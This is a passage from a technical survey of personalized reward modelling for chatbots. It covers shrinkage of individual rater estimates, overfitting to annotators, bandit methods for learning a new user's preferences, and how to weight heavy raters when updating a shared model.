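Both versions predict the same choices, so feedback can't distinguish them. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable $R$ can make a column look arbitrarily similar to any named concept. A developer should examine the complete shared score, $e^\top V\bar w$, and each user's complete score rather than individual columns, because mixing doesn't change the complete scores. The penalties in Eldagla and colleagues' method are also unaffected by mixing, since they apply to $V\bar w$ and $V\delta_i$ rather than the raw weights.

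Developers can still label the axes if they first choose them by a rule. Shenfeld and colleagues sorted the dimensions of their simulated data by how much variation each explained, then asked GPT-4 to name them from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to traits the team had built into the data. These axes describe differences among one set of users, so a different population could produce different axes.

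Mixing can also make stored weights wrong when the shared part is updated. Suppose an update replaces brevity and formality with their sum and difference, but the system keeps the old user weights. A user who wanted short, casual answers has weights of 1 and −1. With the new functions, those weights give 2 × formality, so the system would start sending that user formal answers and ignore length. After retraining the basis, the developer has to refit or convert every user's weights.

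### Users who dislike what others like

LoRe's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out most of the mixing just described, but it also limits which users the model can represent. With a single basis function, every user's weight must be 1, so LoRe becomes an ordinary pooled model. Dropping the sum-to-one rule would let users differ in how decisively they choose, but the model still couldn't represent a user who dislikes what the function rewards.

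Signed weights solve this, since a weight of −1 on brevity describes a user who likes long answers. LoRe can get the same effect by adding a second basis function that rewards length. Weights of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on length then amount to 0.4 on brevity, and swapping them gives −0.4. LoRe can represent only blends of its basis functions, so it needs enough of them for the blends to cover all its users' preferences. A small number may work well for most people but fail for those with the most unusual preferences.

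### Choosing a design

The designs differ in how much they need from a new user and in what a developer can do with the user part afterwards.

| Design | New user's data in the tests | Inspecting and correcting the user part | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | About 4 to 50 comparisons | A few weights, readable only through the scores they produce | Substitute the average user's weights |
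| PReF | 5 to 20 comparisons | As in LoRe, with labels possible after choosing axes | Substitute average weights, because zero weights remove shared preferences too |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 5 to 50 comparisons | The deviation's effect on any answer is a separate number | Set the deviation to zero |
| P-RLHF | None, with the generic embedding | Many numbers with no direct meaning | Use the generic embedding |
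| PLUS | Past conversations, with or without ratings | A user can read the summary and could edit it | Needs a neutral summary |

The amounts of data are what each team tried, so they don't show how much a user must supply for personalization to work. The teams also used different datasets, and a formatting fault inflated LoRe's published accuracy. The size of the user part gives a rough idea of how easily it can overfit. LoRe may store five numbers per user. P-RLHF's summary experiment used an embedding ten tokens (words or word fragments) long, which is 40,960 numbers in a model that uses 4,096 per token. P-RLHF can partly make up for this by also using a description the user supplies, which helps before any feedback arrives.

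PLUS is the easiest design for users to understand, but a readable summary doesn't guarantee that the reward model follows it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models with and without a written user profile and found that the benefit depended on the underlying model. If a user deletes "prefers short answers" from the summary, the developer should check that the scores change.

Besides helping with privacy, switching off the user part produces the answers that new users get and lets the developer measure what personalization adds. Reward Basis Decomposition is best suited to this because its shared score is already a complete reward model. P-RLHF is next best because its training includes the generic embedding. PLUS is always trained with a summary, so a blank one would differ from its training data and might produce odd scores.

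An explicit population term is therefore the safest starting point for a model that keeps learning from its users, even if the user deviations add little at first. A developer who also wants users to be able to correct their profiles could use a written summary of each user to compute that user's deviation, then add it to a shared score that does not take the summary as input. Editing the summary would then change only that user's deviation.

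## Deciding how far to trust one rater's data

A user's first few ratings reflect chance as well as taste, so a model that fits them closely overfits, predicting the ratings it has seen better than new ones. The main remedy is to shrink the user's estimated preferences towards the population average.

Suppose user $i$'s $n$ ratings depart from a known shared part by $\bar s_i$ on average. Bühlmann's credibility weight, written in terms of the two variances, then gives the estimate

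$$\hat d_i = w\,\bar s_i, \qquad w=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2/n}$$

The table compares the expected squared error of shrinkage with that of two simpler policies, using a noise variance of 5. Pooling ignores the user's own ratings, while a separate fit uses only those ratings.

| Individual variance | Ratings | Weight on own ratings | Error, pooling | Error, separate fit | Error, shrinkage |
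|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (strong individuality) | 1 | 0.44 | 4 | 5 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 (weak individuality) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

When tastes hardly differ, fitting a user separately after one rating is twenty times worse than ignoring that user. Many users give only a few ratings. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset in which 90,000 people cast 240,000 votes on chatbot answers, an average of fewer than three each.

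The formula gives everyone the same noise variance, but some raters are more careless than others. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. A score of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the number of ratings. If a rater's noise variance is 20 instead of 5, the weight after five ratings falls from 0.80 to 0.50 in the strong case. Ten repeats per rater are too few to measure each rater's noise variance reliably, so the developer should shrink the noise estimates towards their average as well.

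### Estimating how much users differ

Users' averages would differ even if everyone had the same taste, because each average contains some noise. To estimate the individual variance, the developer subtracts the spread that noise alone would produce:

$$\hat\sigma_d^2=\text{variance of users' averages}-\frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

Suppose users give five ratings each, the noise variance is 5 and their averages have a variance of 1.3. Noise accounts for 1.0 of this, which leaves 0.3 for taste and gives a weight of 0.23.

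If the averages had a variance of 0.9, the estimate would be −0.1. A variance can't be negative, so the developer sets the estimate to zero, which makes every weight zero and gives all users the shared score. A zero means the averages differ no more than noise alone would make them differ, but users' preferences may still differ. With a true individual variance of 0.25 and five ratings per user, a sample of 20 users would give zero about 29% of the time, and a sample of 100 users about 7%. A zero from a small pilot is therefore a poor reason to abandon personalization.

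### Calibrating 1,394 raters

Raj applies this procedure to PRISM's 0–100 ratings in PEBS. The method starts from a reward model trained on everyone's choices and leaves it unchanged. It then assumes that rater $i$ turns an answer's reward $r$ into a rating along a straight line:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_i r+\beta_i+\text{noise}$$

The slope $\alpha_i$ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset $\beta_i$ is the rating at a reward of zero. Raj centres each rater's rewards, so a reward of zero corresponds to an average answer for that rater.

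PEBS first fits a separate line to the ratings of each person who gave at least six. It then estimates the sampling variance of each slope as the noise variance divided by the product of the number of ratings, $n$, and the variance of the rewards. A rater who saw only similar answers therefore has an uncertain slope even after many ratings. Next, PEBS subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes and sets any negative result to zero. Finally, it moves each slope towards a population average that gives more weight to more certain slopes. It treats the offsets in the same way.

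Raj estimates that offsets vary between raters with a variance of 115.7 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. After six ratings, an offset's sampling variance is 23.5²/6, or about 92, so its weight is 0.56. If those ratings put someone's offset 20 points below the average, PEBS uses an offset 11 points below the average. For the most active rater, who gave 144 ratings, the weight is 0.97.

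On ratings left out of the fit, the typical error was 25.52 points with one calibration for all raters, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Separate lines therefore account for 1.79 points of the 2.19-point reduction in error, and shrinkage for the other 0.40.

Shrinkage matters more when ratings are scarce. In tests with fewer ratings per person, separate lines needed 20 ratings to match the single calibration, while shrinkage beat it with five or more. But with about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the single calibration. That should never happen on average if the variances are right, so either the estimated variances were off or the ratings didn't fit the method's assumptions. Raj recommends using the single calibration until a user has given five ratings.

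Raj's random splits also made the method look better than it was. They put ratings from the same conversation in both the training and test data, so a rater's passing mood can look like a lasting habit. Shrinkage cut the error by 8.58% with random splits, but only by 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations.

### Scale use or taste

PEBS can't improve pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the answer the rater preferred. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. One rater's line, $10r+40$, turns these into 52 and 44, and another's, $4r+60$, turns them into 64.8 and 61.6. The first answer scores higher both times because a line with a positive slope preserves their order. Pair accuracy on PRISM was 68.34% both with one calibration and with PEBS.

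The method can still improve estimates of how strongly someone prefers an answer. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, fell by 5.7% on held-out pairs, though it hardly changed for the typical pair.

To find out where the gain in predicted ratings came from, Raj shuffled the rewards so they carried no information about the answers. Shrinking the offsets still helped, because the method could still learn that some people give higher numbers than others. With the real rewards, shrinking only the offsets cut the error by 7.46%, and shrinking only the slopes cut it by 0.74%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting for harsh and lenient raters, as the Netflix model does for Joe.

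The slopes did need real rewards, but they are still ambiguous. A rater with a flat slope may use a narrow part of the scale, or may like different answers from the ones the reward model scores highly. PEBS can't separate these explanations, so its gains don't show that raters' tastes differ.

The method also failed to transfer to some other settings. On MultiPref, which records preferences in five steps instead of on a continuous scale, Raj's formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. In another test, PEBS more than doubled the error for reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. That test treated five qualities of an answer, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters, so it is weak evidence about differences between people. On PRISM itself, the gain held for all three base models Raj tried, including a smaller Llama.

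### When a model learns its annotators

A model can also overfit to its raters as a group by learning the habits of the particular people in its training data. To detect this, the developer has to test it on people who contributed no training data.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) is the classic demonstration, though it concerns people who wrote questions instead of rating answers. Geva and colleagues trained the language model BERT on three datasets. When they held out five writers at a time from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. In MNLI, which had 380 writers and far more examples, accuracy changed by less than five points in either direction.

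To check whether the held-out writers had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved a small part of each writer's questions into the training data. In OpenBookQA and a third dataset, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity with the writer had lowered the model's accuracy.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on raters. They gave Llama 3 8B the kind of output layer that reward models use and trained it to predict how 2,614 people had judged texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Including an identifier for each rater improved predictions greatly when the training data contained other ratings by that person. The gain was negligible for new raters, as one would expect, since an unfamiliar identifier carries no information.

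Descriptions of raters were more misleading. Age, gender, race and education improved predictions for known raters but barely helped for new ones. The improvement came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the description worked as an identifier, and the improvement doesn't show that the model had learned how groups differ.

Many evaluations would not detect this. For example, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a contest in predicting individual raters' judgements, in which every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data.

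Reward models trained on many people may be less vulnerable. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, split PRISM users into two halves, trained on one and tested on both, and repeated this with 20 random splits. A pooled reward model scored 64.3% on users from its training half and 64.2% on the others, so it had not noticeably learned particular people's preferences.

The personalized models in that test overfitted in a different way. LoRe scored about 63% on both halves, below the pooled model, because it fits each user's weights to very few comparisons, whether or not the user took part in training. Cai and colleagues' method starts every user at a learned common set of weights and takes one small step towards that user's data, which has much the same effect as shrinkage. The method scored 64.9% with the pretrained model that most of the other methods used, compared with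 63.1% when it fitted each user's weights independently.

### Tuning the amount of shrinkage

In a large reward model, the developer usually sets the amount of shrinkage through a penalty on the user part instead of calculating it from variances. Held-out data can guide the choice:

1. Set aside a fifth of the users and a fifth of the prompts. For the remaining users, also hold out whole conversations.
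2. Train one model with full pooling, one with almost no penalty on the user part, and several in between.
3. For each held-out user, fit the user part to the first 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 ratings in turn, and predict the rest.
4. Choose the penalty with the lowest log loss on the held-out ratings. Pair accuracy alone can miss improvements in the estimated strength of preferences.
5. Compare training and test results at each penalty. If weakening the penalty improves only the training results, the user part is memorizing noise.

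In one comparison, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on training pairs and 61% on test pairs. Any flexible model fits its training data better, so a gap isn't always harmful, but one this large is a clear warning of overfitting. Comparing the model with one that pools all users' data matters more, because it shows whether the user-specific part is worth having at all.

Splitting by both user and prompt helps to locate the fault:

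| Test data | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Known users, new prompts | The user part memorized particular answers |
| New users, known prompts | The shared part absorbed the training users' habits |
| New users, new prompts | Either fault, under conditions closest to a new user's first visit |

A fixed penalty also has to have less effect as a user provides more comparisons. It does in the method of Eldagla and colleagues, where the data from a user with 500 comparisons can outweigh the penalty. But if the developer averages the loss within each user, as LoRe does, the penalty affects that user as strongly as someone with five comparisons. One solution is to average the loss within each user when fitting the shared part, and to sum it over the user's comparisons when fitting that user's deviation.

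### The cost to unusual users

Shrinkage minimizes the average error over all users, but it doesn't serve all of them equally well. For a user whose true departure from the shared part is $d$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2d^2+w^2\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

The first term grows with the square of the departure. With strong individuality and five ratings, the errors are:

| True departure | Pooling | Separate fit | Shrinkage |
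|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 2.08 |

A separate fit would be better for users more than 3 points from the average, who make up about 13% of the total if tastes follow a normal distribution. Pooling would be better for the 32% within about 0.8 points, because the average suits them and their few noisy ratings pull the estimate away from it.

By this reasoning, the raters whom PEBS predicts less accurately than pooling does should mostly be those near the average. Raj reports that PEBS did worse than the single calibration for 28.1% of raters, but presents this as a harm to minority raters. Unusual raters are instead the ones whom PEBS predicts less accurately than separate fits do, and separate fits did better for about 23% of raters.

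Other evidence suggests that algorithms predict unusual people's ratings less accurately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of individual ratings. Squared error rose by 2.5% of the scale's squared range (250 squared points on a 100-point scale) for each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. However, careless raters also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their noise, so the result doesn't show how much of the error comes from neglecting unusual tastes.

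Cai and colleagues report that even their method predicted only about 38% of choices for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, which is below chance. But the median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons, so using half for testing leaves about ten. If a model were 65% accurate for everybody, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37% on ten pairs each through bad luck. A fairer test would identify unusual users from one part of their data and measure accuracy on another.

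Giving extra weight in training to users whom the model predicts badly barely improved its predictions for such users. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy for the worst tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%. Some of the users given extra weight probably had unusual tastes, but others were inconsistent or unlucky, and extra weight on their data makes the model fit noise.

### Shrinking towards something other than the average

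The simplest way to help unusual users is to assume that tastes vary more than they seem to. Suppose the true individual variance is 4 but the developer assumes 16. After one rating, the expected error for a user 6 points from the average falls from 12.1 to 4.9. The average error over all users rises from 2.2 to 3.1, because the estimates for more typical users get worse.

Shrinking each user's estimate towards a group average can avoid this if the group is well chosen. Demographic groups appear to be a poor choice. Of the six traits Raj tested, only gender was clearly related to how PRISM raters used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in their offsets. Groups learned from people's ratings look more promising. P-GenRM, which sorts users by learned prototypes, cut the error on held-out conversations by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS.

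A mixture model calculates the probability that a user belongs to each group and averages the resulting estimates, so it doesn't have to assign the user to one group. In the earlier example of two camps, one user in ten hates long answers. If a new user's first rating is 6 points low, ordinary shrinkage estimates a departure of −2.7. The mixture gives a 90% chance that this user belongs to the minority and estimates −5.4. If the rating is only 3 points low, ordinary shrinkage estimates −1.3 and the mixture −0.3. The mixture therefore adjusts more than ordinary shrinkage after the large surprise and less after the small one. It works only if the camps exist and the developer has enough data to find them.

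A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which gives more probability to extreme tastes, behaves similarly without assuming camps. It shrinks small departures strongly and large ones much less. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, use a prior that a neural network learned from millions of synthetic datasets. On records of yogurt purchases, their method predicted choices better than the standard method, which assumes normally distributed tastes. The advantage was largest for shoppers with 10 to 40 purchases, the range in which Liu and Zhang say ordinary shrinkage most distorts unusual people's estimates. But a developer can't inspect the learned prior to see in which direction it pulls a particular user's estimate.

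## Updating the estimate of a new user during use

Developers can use shrinkage to decide what to conclude from a user's first few ratings. In live use, they also decide which answers the user sees, and therefore which answers get rated. If a system gives every new user long answers because most people like them, it learns little about whether this user would prefer short ones. Showing a short answer would help it find out, but might annoy a user who likes long ones.

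### Bandit problems and regret

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each play gives the gambler a chance of winning and some information about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover that another pays more, but testing all of them forever wastes coins on the bad ones.

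As in Kang's theorem, regret measures the total shortfall from the best available choices. In a dueling bandit problem, the user sees two answers and picks one, so both answers count. If the best answer is worth $u^*$ to the user and the two on display are worth $u_1$ and $u_2$, the regret for that round is

$$r = (u^* - u_1) + (u^* - u_2)$$

Suppose three candidate answers are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Showing the first and third loses 0.4 compared with showing the best answer twice. A system that has to show two different answers loses at least 0.1, which is the loss from showing the best two, so the other 0.3 was avoidable.

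Thompson sampling is a popular way to balance learning about a user against serving them. The system keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible preferences, draws one set at random, and shows whatever would be best if the draw were correct. It experiments less as it becomes more certain. Suppose its estimate of how much a user favours short answers over long ones is a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. About 31% of draws are positive, so it shows the short answer 31% of the time. If later feedback leaves the mean unchanged but cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, that share falls to 2%.

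### Starting from earlier users

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents CODuel, a method for a tutoring chatbot with six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. Students arrive one after another. Each asks 24 questions and, for each question, chooses between two answers in different styles. No student returns, so before a newcomer's first choice, CODuel's estimate of their preferences is based entirely on data from other people.

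CODuel describes each student by seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each of the six styles, and the seventh is the weight on a score for how well a style suits the question. A separate model computes that score from the question and a description of each style. As in LoRe, the value of an answer to the student is a weighted sum.

After each session, CODuel refits a mixture model to the choices of all earlier students. Each component describes a recurring pattern of preferences, with its own mean and spread. An extra, broad component favours no style and allows for a student unlike any before. After $n$ sessions, this extra component's weight is at least $20/(20+n)$, a minimum that falls to half after 20 students and about 5% after 350.

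The mixture is the starting belief (the prior) about the next student. Each choice shifts the estimate within every component and moves weight towards the components that predicted the choice. Suppose 70% of earlier students liked worked examples and 30% liked guiding questions, and each kind of student picks their favourite over the other style 80% of the time. A newcomer who picks guiding questions has a 63% chance of belonging to the second group. Picking them again raises the chance to 87%.

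CODuel chooses what to show with a lookahead rule. For every pair of styles, it computes

$$\text{regret now} + \text{questions left} \times \text{expected regret per question after the student's choice}$$

and shows the pair with the lowest total. Suppose half of all students value worked examples at 1 and guiding questions at 0, the other half the reverse, and everyone values proofs and analogies at 0.7. Showing proofs with analogies costs 0.6, which is the cheapest option for a single question. But the student's choice between them reveals nothing, so the next question will cost 0.6 too. Showing worked examples with guiding questions costs 1.0. If students pick their favourite 90% of the time, the system can then pair the likely favourite with proofs, at an expected cost of 0.4 per question. The more expensive pair is worth showing if more than two questions remain.

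The last component is a gate that switches between the population learner and a simpler learner, which starts every student from the broad prior and uses only that student's choices. CODuel runs both learners, and each predicts every choice before it arrives. The population learner selects what to show only after at least eight completed sessions, and only while its average advantage over the simpler learner in predicting those sessions exceeds half a standard error. Otherwise, the simpler learner selects what to show.

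### The TutorDuel test

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on TutorDuel, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the students. Its three main test groups have 350 students each. The first repeats eight hand-written profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline. In the second, Composite, every student has a different combination of traits, such as preferred length and tone. The third, Quirky, adds two oddities per student, such as a dislike of numbered lists. The table gives the percentage of avoidable regret that each method removed, compared with showing random pairs.

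| Method | Eight profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of styles for everybody (RUCB) | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Each student alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Learned population mean (HierTS) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Clusters of students (COLDB) | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Oracle with hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The oracle describes each student with the same kind of numbers as CODuel but chooses them in hindsight, so none of its regret comes from having to learn them. Showing each student one fixed pair of styles, also chosen in hindsight, removed 66–76% of avoidable regret. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from finding a student's two best styles quickly.

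CODuel improved as more students arrived. Its avoidable regret per student was 14–16% lower than when learning each student separately in the first quarter of arrivals, and 27–31% lower in the last quarter. Results varied widely between profiles. CODuel removed 61% of avoidable regret for the humanities graduate but only 29% for the student retaking the course.

The lookahead rule contributed little. Always showing the pair that looked best for the current question instead raised avoidable regret by 3.9% with the eight profiles, lowered it by 1.4% on Composite, and made no clear difference on Quirky. This may be because a student's choice between two styles usually reveals something about their preferences anyway, so the system rarely needs to experiment on purpose. Thompson sampling over the mixture's components shows a student two answers chosen for someone else whenever it samples the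 wrong component, and it raised avoidable regret by 22% on the students used for development.

All these students are simulated, and the researchers' profiles and templates determined how their tastes vary. The test therefore can't show how much real students have in common, which determines how much sharing data helps. Simulated students also answer every time, keep the same tastes throughout a session, and never tire of reading two answers to each of 24 questions.

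Two of the researchers checked the simulation by judging which answer the described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. The model's choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers matched each other 70% of the time. The model seems to interpret a profile about as well as a careful reader does, but neither researcher was a student of the kind described, and one of them had written the profiles. CODuel also ranked first when a different model simulated the students. Nobody measured learning, and the style a student picks may not be the one that teaches best.

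### Why the spread matters as well as the mean

HierTS learns the average student's preferences from earlier sessions, but not how students vary around that average. It did better than learning each student's preferences separately on Composite and Quirky, but worse with the eight profiles. A similar method, Meta-TS, showed the same pattern.

The make-up of the groups probably explains this. If we leave out variation from question to question, the beholder index (the individual share of stable taste) is 0.88 for the eight profiles, 0.70 for Composite and 0.73 for Quirky. When nearly all taste is individual, few students resemble the average student, so starting from the average doesn't help much.

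As with shrinkage, the spread determines how quickly the system should move away from the average. If the assumed spread is too small, the estimate for every new user stays close to the average for the whole session. Tuning on the development students gave HierTS a very small spread, but even its best setting for the eight profiles removed only 24% of avoidable regret.

A learned spread also includes correlations between preferences. Suppose students who like proofs more than average tend to like analogies less, with a correlation of −0.8. If a new student's choices raise the estimate of how much they like proofs by one standard deviation, the estimate for analogies falls by 0.8 standard deviations, even if the student has never seen an analogy.

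To test whether it helps to model how much students differ, Puech and colleagues replaced CODuel's mixture with a single narrow type, which assumes that students barely differ. Avoidable regret rose by 30% on the eight profiles, 9% on Composite and 12% on Quirky. Compared with the mixture, a single normal distribution with a learned spread was 7% worse on the eight profiles and about 2% better on the other two groups. Modelling the spread therefore helped in all three groups, but modelling separate types helped only where the population consisted of a few distinct types.

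### When earlier users mislead

A system that learns from earlier users can also find patterns that don't apply to the next one. Puech and colleagues simulated users whose tastes had no shared structure. Without its gate, CODuel had 13% more avoidable regret than learning each user's tastes separately. With the gate, the difference disappeared. The other methods that shared data between users had no gate, and they had 48–207% more avoidable regret than separate learning.

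The gate did little harm when sharing was useful. Removing it lowered avoidable regret by 1.5% on Composite and made no clear difference with the other two TutorDuel groups. The protection is worth that small loss for a developer who doesn't know whether new users will resemble past ones. But the gate depends on an average over past users, so it can stay open when population knowledge helps most people and harms a few.

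### Clustering users or starting from scratch

Clustering sorts users into groups and treats each group as one user with more data. COLDB links a new user to everybody at first, then cuts a link when two users' estimated preferences differ too much. In the numerical simulation, 20 choices per user were too few to separate the groups, and COLDB performed much like a single pooled model. With 80 choices per user and two types of user, it found both types, and its avoidable regret was about a third of the pooled model's.

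Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, analyse what clustering gains and costs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bound on the loss from imperfect recommendations is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\bigl(1+\gamma\sqrt{N}\bigr)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of preference dimensions, and $\gamma$ is the largest difference allowed between two users in the same group. $N$ is the number of comparisons from group members whose preferences differ from the user's, and $\lambda$ measures how much information the pooled data contain about the dimension they cover worst. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $N$ is 100, the numerator doubles. Pooling then improves the bound only if it more than quadruples $\lambda$.

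Their second algorithm asks the user for extra comparisons on the dimension that the data cover worst. If the data contain many choices between long and short answers but few between formal and casual ones, the next pair should differ in formality. When coverage is very uneven, one such comparison can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones. In their experiments, adding comparisons chosen this way reduced the loss by 58% compared with adding random ones. This is consistent with the small benefit of CODuel's lookahead rule, because the loss here measures only the quality of the resulting recommendations and doesn't count the worse answers shown to the user along the way.

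*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate reward network from scratch for each user. While the model writes, T-POP adds the network's score for each candidate token to the model's probability for it. The model writes two answers to every prompt. Both follow the current estimate of the user's taste, but the second also gets a bonus for differing from the first and from earlier answers. The user picks one, and the network trains on the choice.

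In the tests of T-POP, GPT-4o played users who wanted answers with one quality, such as conciseness. The answers matched that preference much better after 20 choices and best after 40 to 60, then stayed level or got slightly worse, possibly because of overfitting. Twenty choices are a lot to ask of someone who could type "be concise", and later users have to make as many as the first. However, T-POP isn't limited to a fixed list of styles, and it needs no data from other users, so one user's quirks can't affect another's answers.

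*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) also learns each user's preferences separately, to decide which parts of a product's reviews to summarize. The method subtracts the user's usual rating from each new rating before learning from it. In a human study, people preferred summaries tailored to a given scenario over generic ones 69.9% of the time. This supports tailoring the summaries, but the method's ability to learn a person's interests was tested only with simulated feedback.

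### Activity suggestions for real people

Trials in mobile health have tested similar methods on people. The HeartSteps app suggests short walks and has to learn when a suggestion will get a particular person to move. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, predict the logarithm of a person's step count over the next 30 minutes from features such as location and recent activity. Person $i$'s weights on these features are

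$$w_i = w_{\text{pop}} + u_i$$

where $w_{\text{pop}}$ is the shared part and $u_i$ is the individual part. The algorithm assumes that the individual parts follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and it chooses whether to send a suggestion by Thompson sampling.

IntelligentPooling also estimates how much people differ by finding the variances that make the observed step counts most probable. These variances set how strongly it shrinks each person's weights towards the shared ones. The algorithm re-estimated the variances every seven days in simulations, and updated the posterior distribution of the weights once a day in the live pilot.

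Tomkins and colleagues based the simulations on an earlier six-week trial with 41 sedentary adults. They simulated populations that were uniform, split into two groups, or smoothly varied. IntelligentPooling had 26% less regret than an earlier method that shares data along a network of similar users. In the two-group population, an activity suggestion was the right message in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other. The algorithms sent it this often:

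| Algorithm | Group that should get it 75% of the time | Group that should get it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 49% | 46% |
| Each person alone | 65% | 49% |
| Network of similar users | 57% | 35% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

Full pooling barely distinguished the groups, though it worked very well when all users responded alike. The network method distinguished them about as well as IntelligentPooling, but Tomkins and colleagues had given it partly accurate information about which users were similar.

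The pilot added ten people to a 90-day trial of HeartSteps for adults with mild high blood pressure. The app had five chances a day to send a suggestion, but people were available only about 23% of the time, which left roughly 100 decisions per person. With so little data, the team let only two weights vary between people, one for general activity level and one for overall response to suggestions.

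The team then fitted the pilot data in three ways. Fitting each person's data separately hardly moved the estimates from their starting values. Full pooling moved them but gave everyone the same estimated response. IntelligentPooling also moved them, and it found differences between people with much less uncertainty than the separate fits. The pilot shows that the method can run in a live trial, but it didn't run other algorithms alongside it, and ten people are too few to establish that the differences were real.

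Newer field studies have also had little data per person. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a 28-day study of messages about physical activity, each day's message came from one of five methods, chosen at random. A participant therefore received only five or six messages from each method, and the bandit algorithms learned from all participants together.

*Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a mixture-based bandit that recommended quiz questions. Among 52 users from the largest groups, the proportion of correct answers improved by 0.062 more for treated users than for controls, which was barely statistically significant. Among all 96 users with enough data, the difference was 0.033, which could easily be due to chance. The other 617 of the 713 registered users gave too little usable data to be included in either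 comparison.

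## Updating the shared model without letting a few users steer it

An update to the shared model changes everyone's answers, so the developer first has to decide whose feedback counts and how much.

Suppose a chatbot starts ending each answer with a summary, and 1,000 users rate the change. Ten of them give 200 ratings each and the other 990 give one each, so ten people supply 67% of the ratings. If all ten like the summaries and 60% of the others dislike them, 80% of the ratings are favourable, although only 41% of users like the summaries. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings will score answers with summaries higher, even though most users don't want them.

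The developer can count every user once, as LoRe does, by dividing the weight of each rating by the number its author gave. A looser rule caps how many ratings from one user enter the training data. The variances from the earlier examples give a third option. If users' tastes are independent, the most precise average gives a user with $k$ ratings a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2/k}$$

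If the individual variance is 4 and the noise variance is 5, a user with 200 ratings should count 2.2 times as much as a user with one rating, and more ratings cannot raise that ratio above 2.25.

| Rule | Weight of the ten heavy raters | Support for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts once | 67% | 80% |
| At most 20 ratings per user | 17% | 50% |
| At most 5 ratings per user | 5% | 43% |
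| Weights from the formula | 2% | 41% |
| Every user counts once | 1% | 41% |

A cap of 20 discards 90% of each heavy rater's data and still produces a tie. The formula gives nearly the same result as one vote per user, so the simpler rule is usually enough.

Counting every rating equally also wastes data. With the same variances, the plain average of all 2,990 ratings is about as precise as an average of single ratings from 50 people. Counting each user once gives an average about as precise as single ratings from 1,000. Even deleting the ten heavy raters' data would give the developer a more precise average than pooling it.

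### When heavy users should count for more

A reasonable argument against one vote per user is that an update affects someone who uses a chatbot all day far more than someone who opens it once a month. A developer who wants the best average answer, rather than the largest number of satisfied users, would weight users by how much they use the product. The number of ratings is a poor measure of usage because some people rate constantly and others never do.

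In an autocomplete tool, the two measures nearly coincide, since almost every suggestion gets a reaction. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

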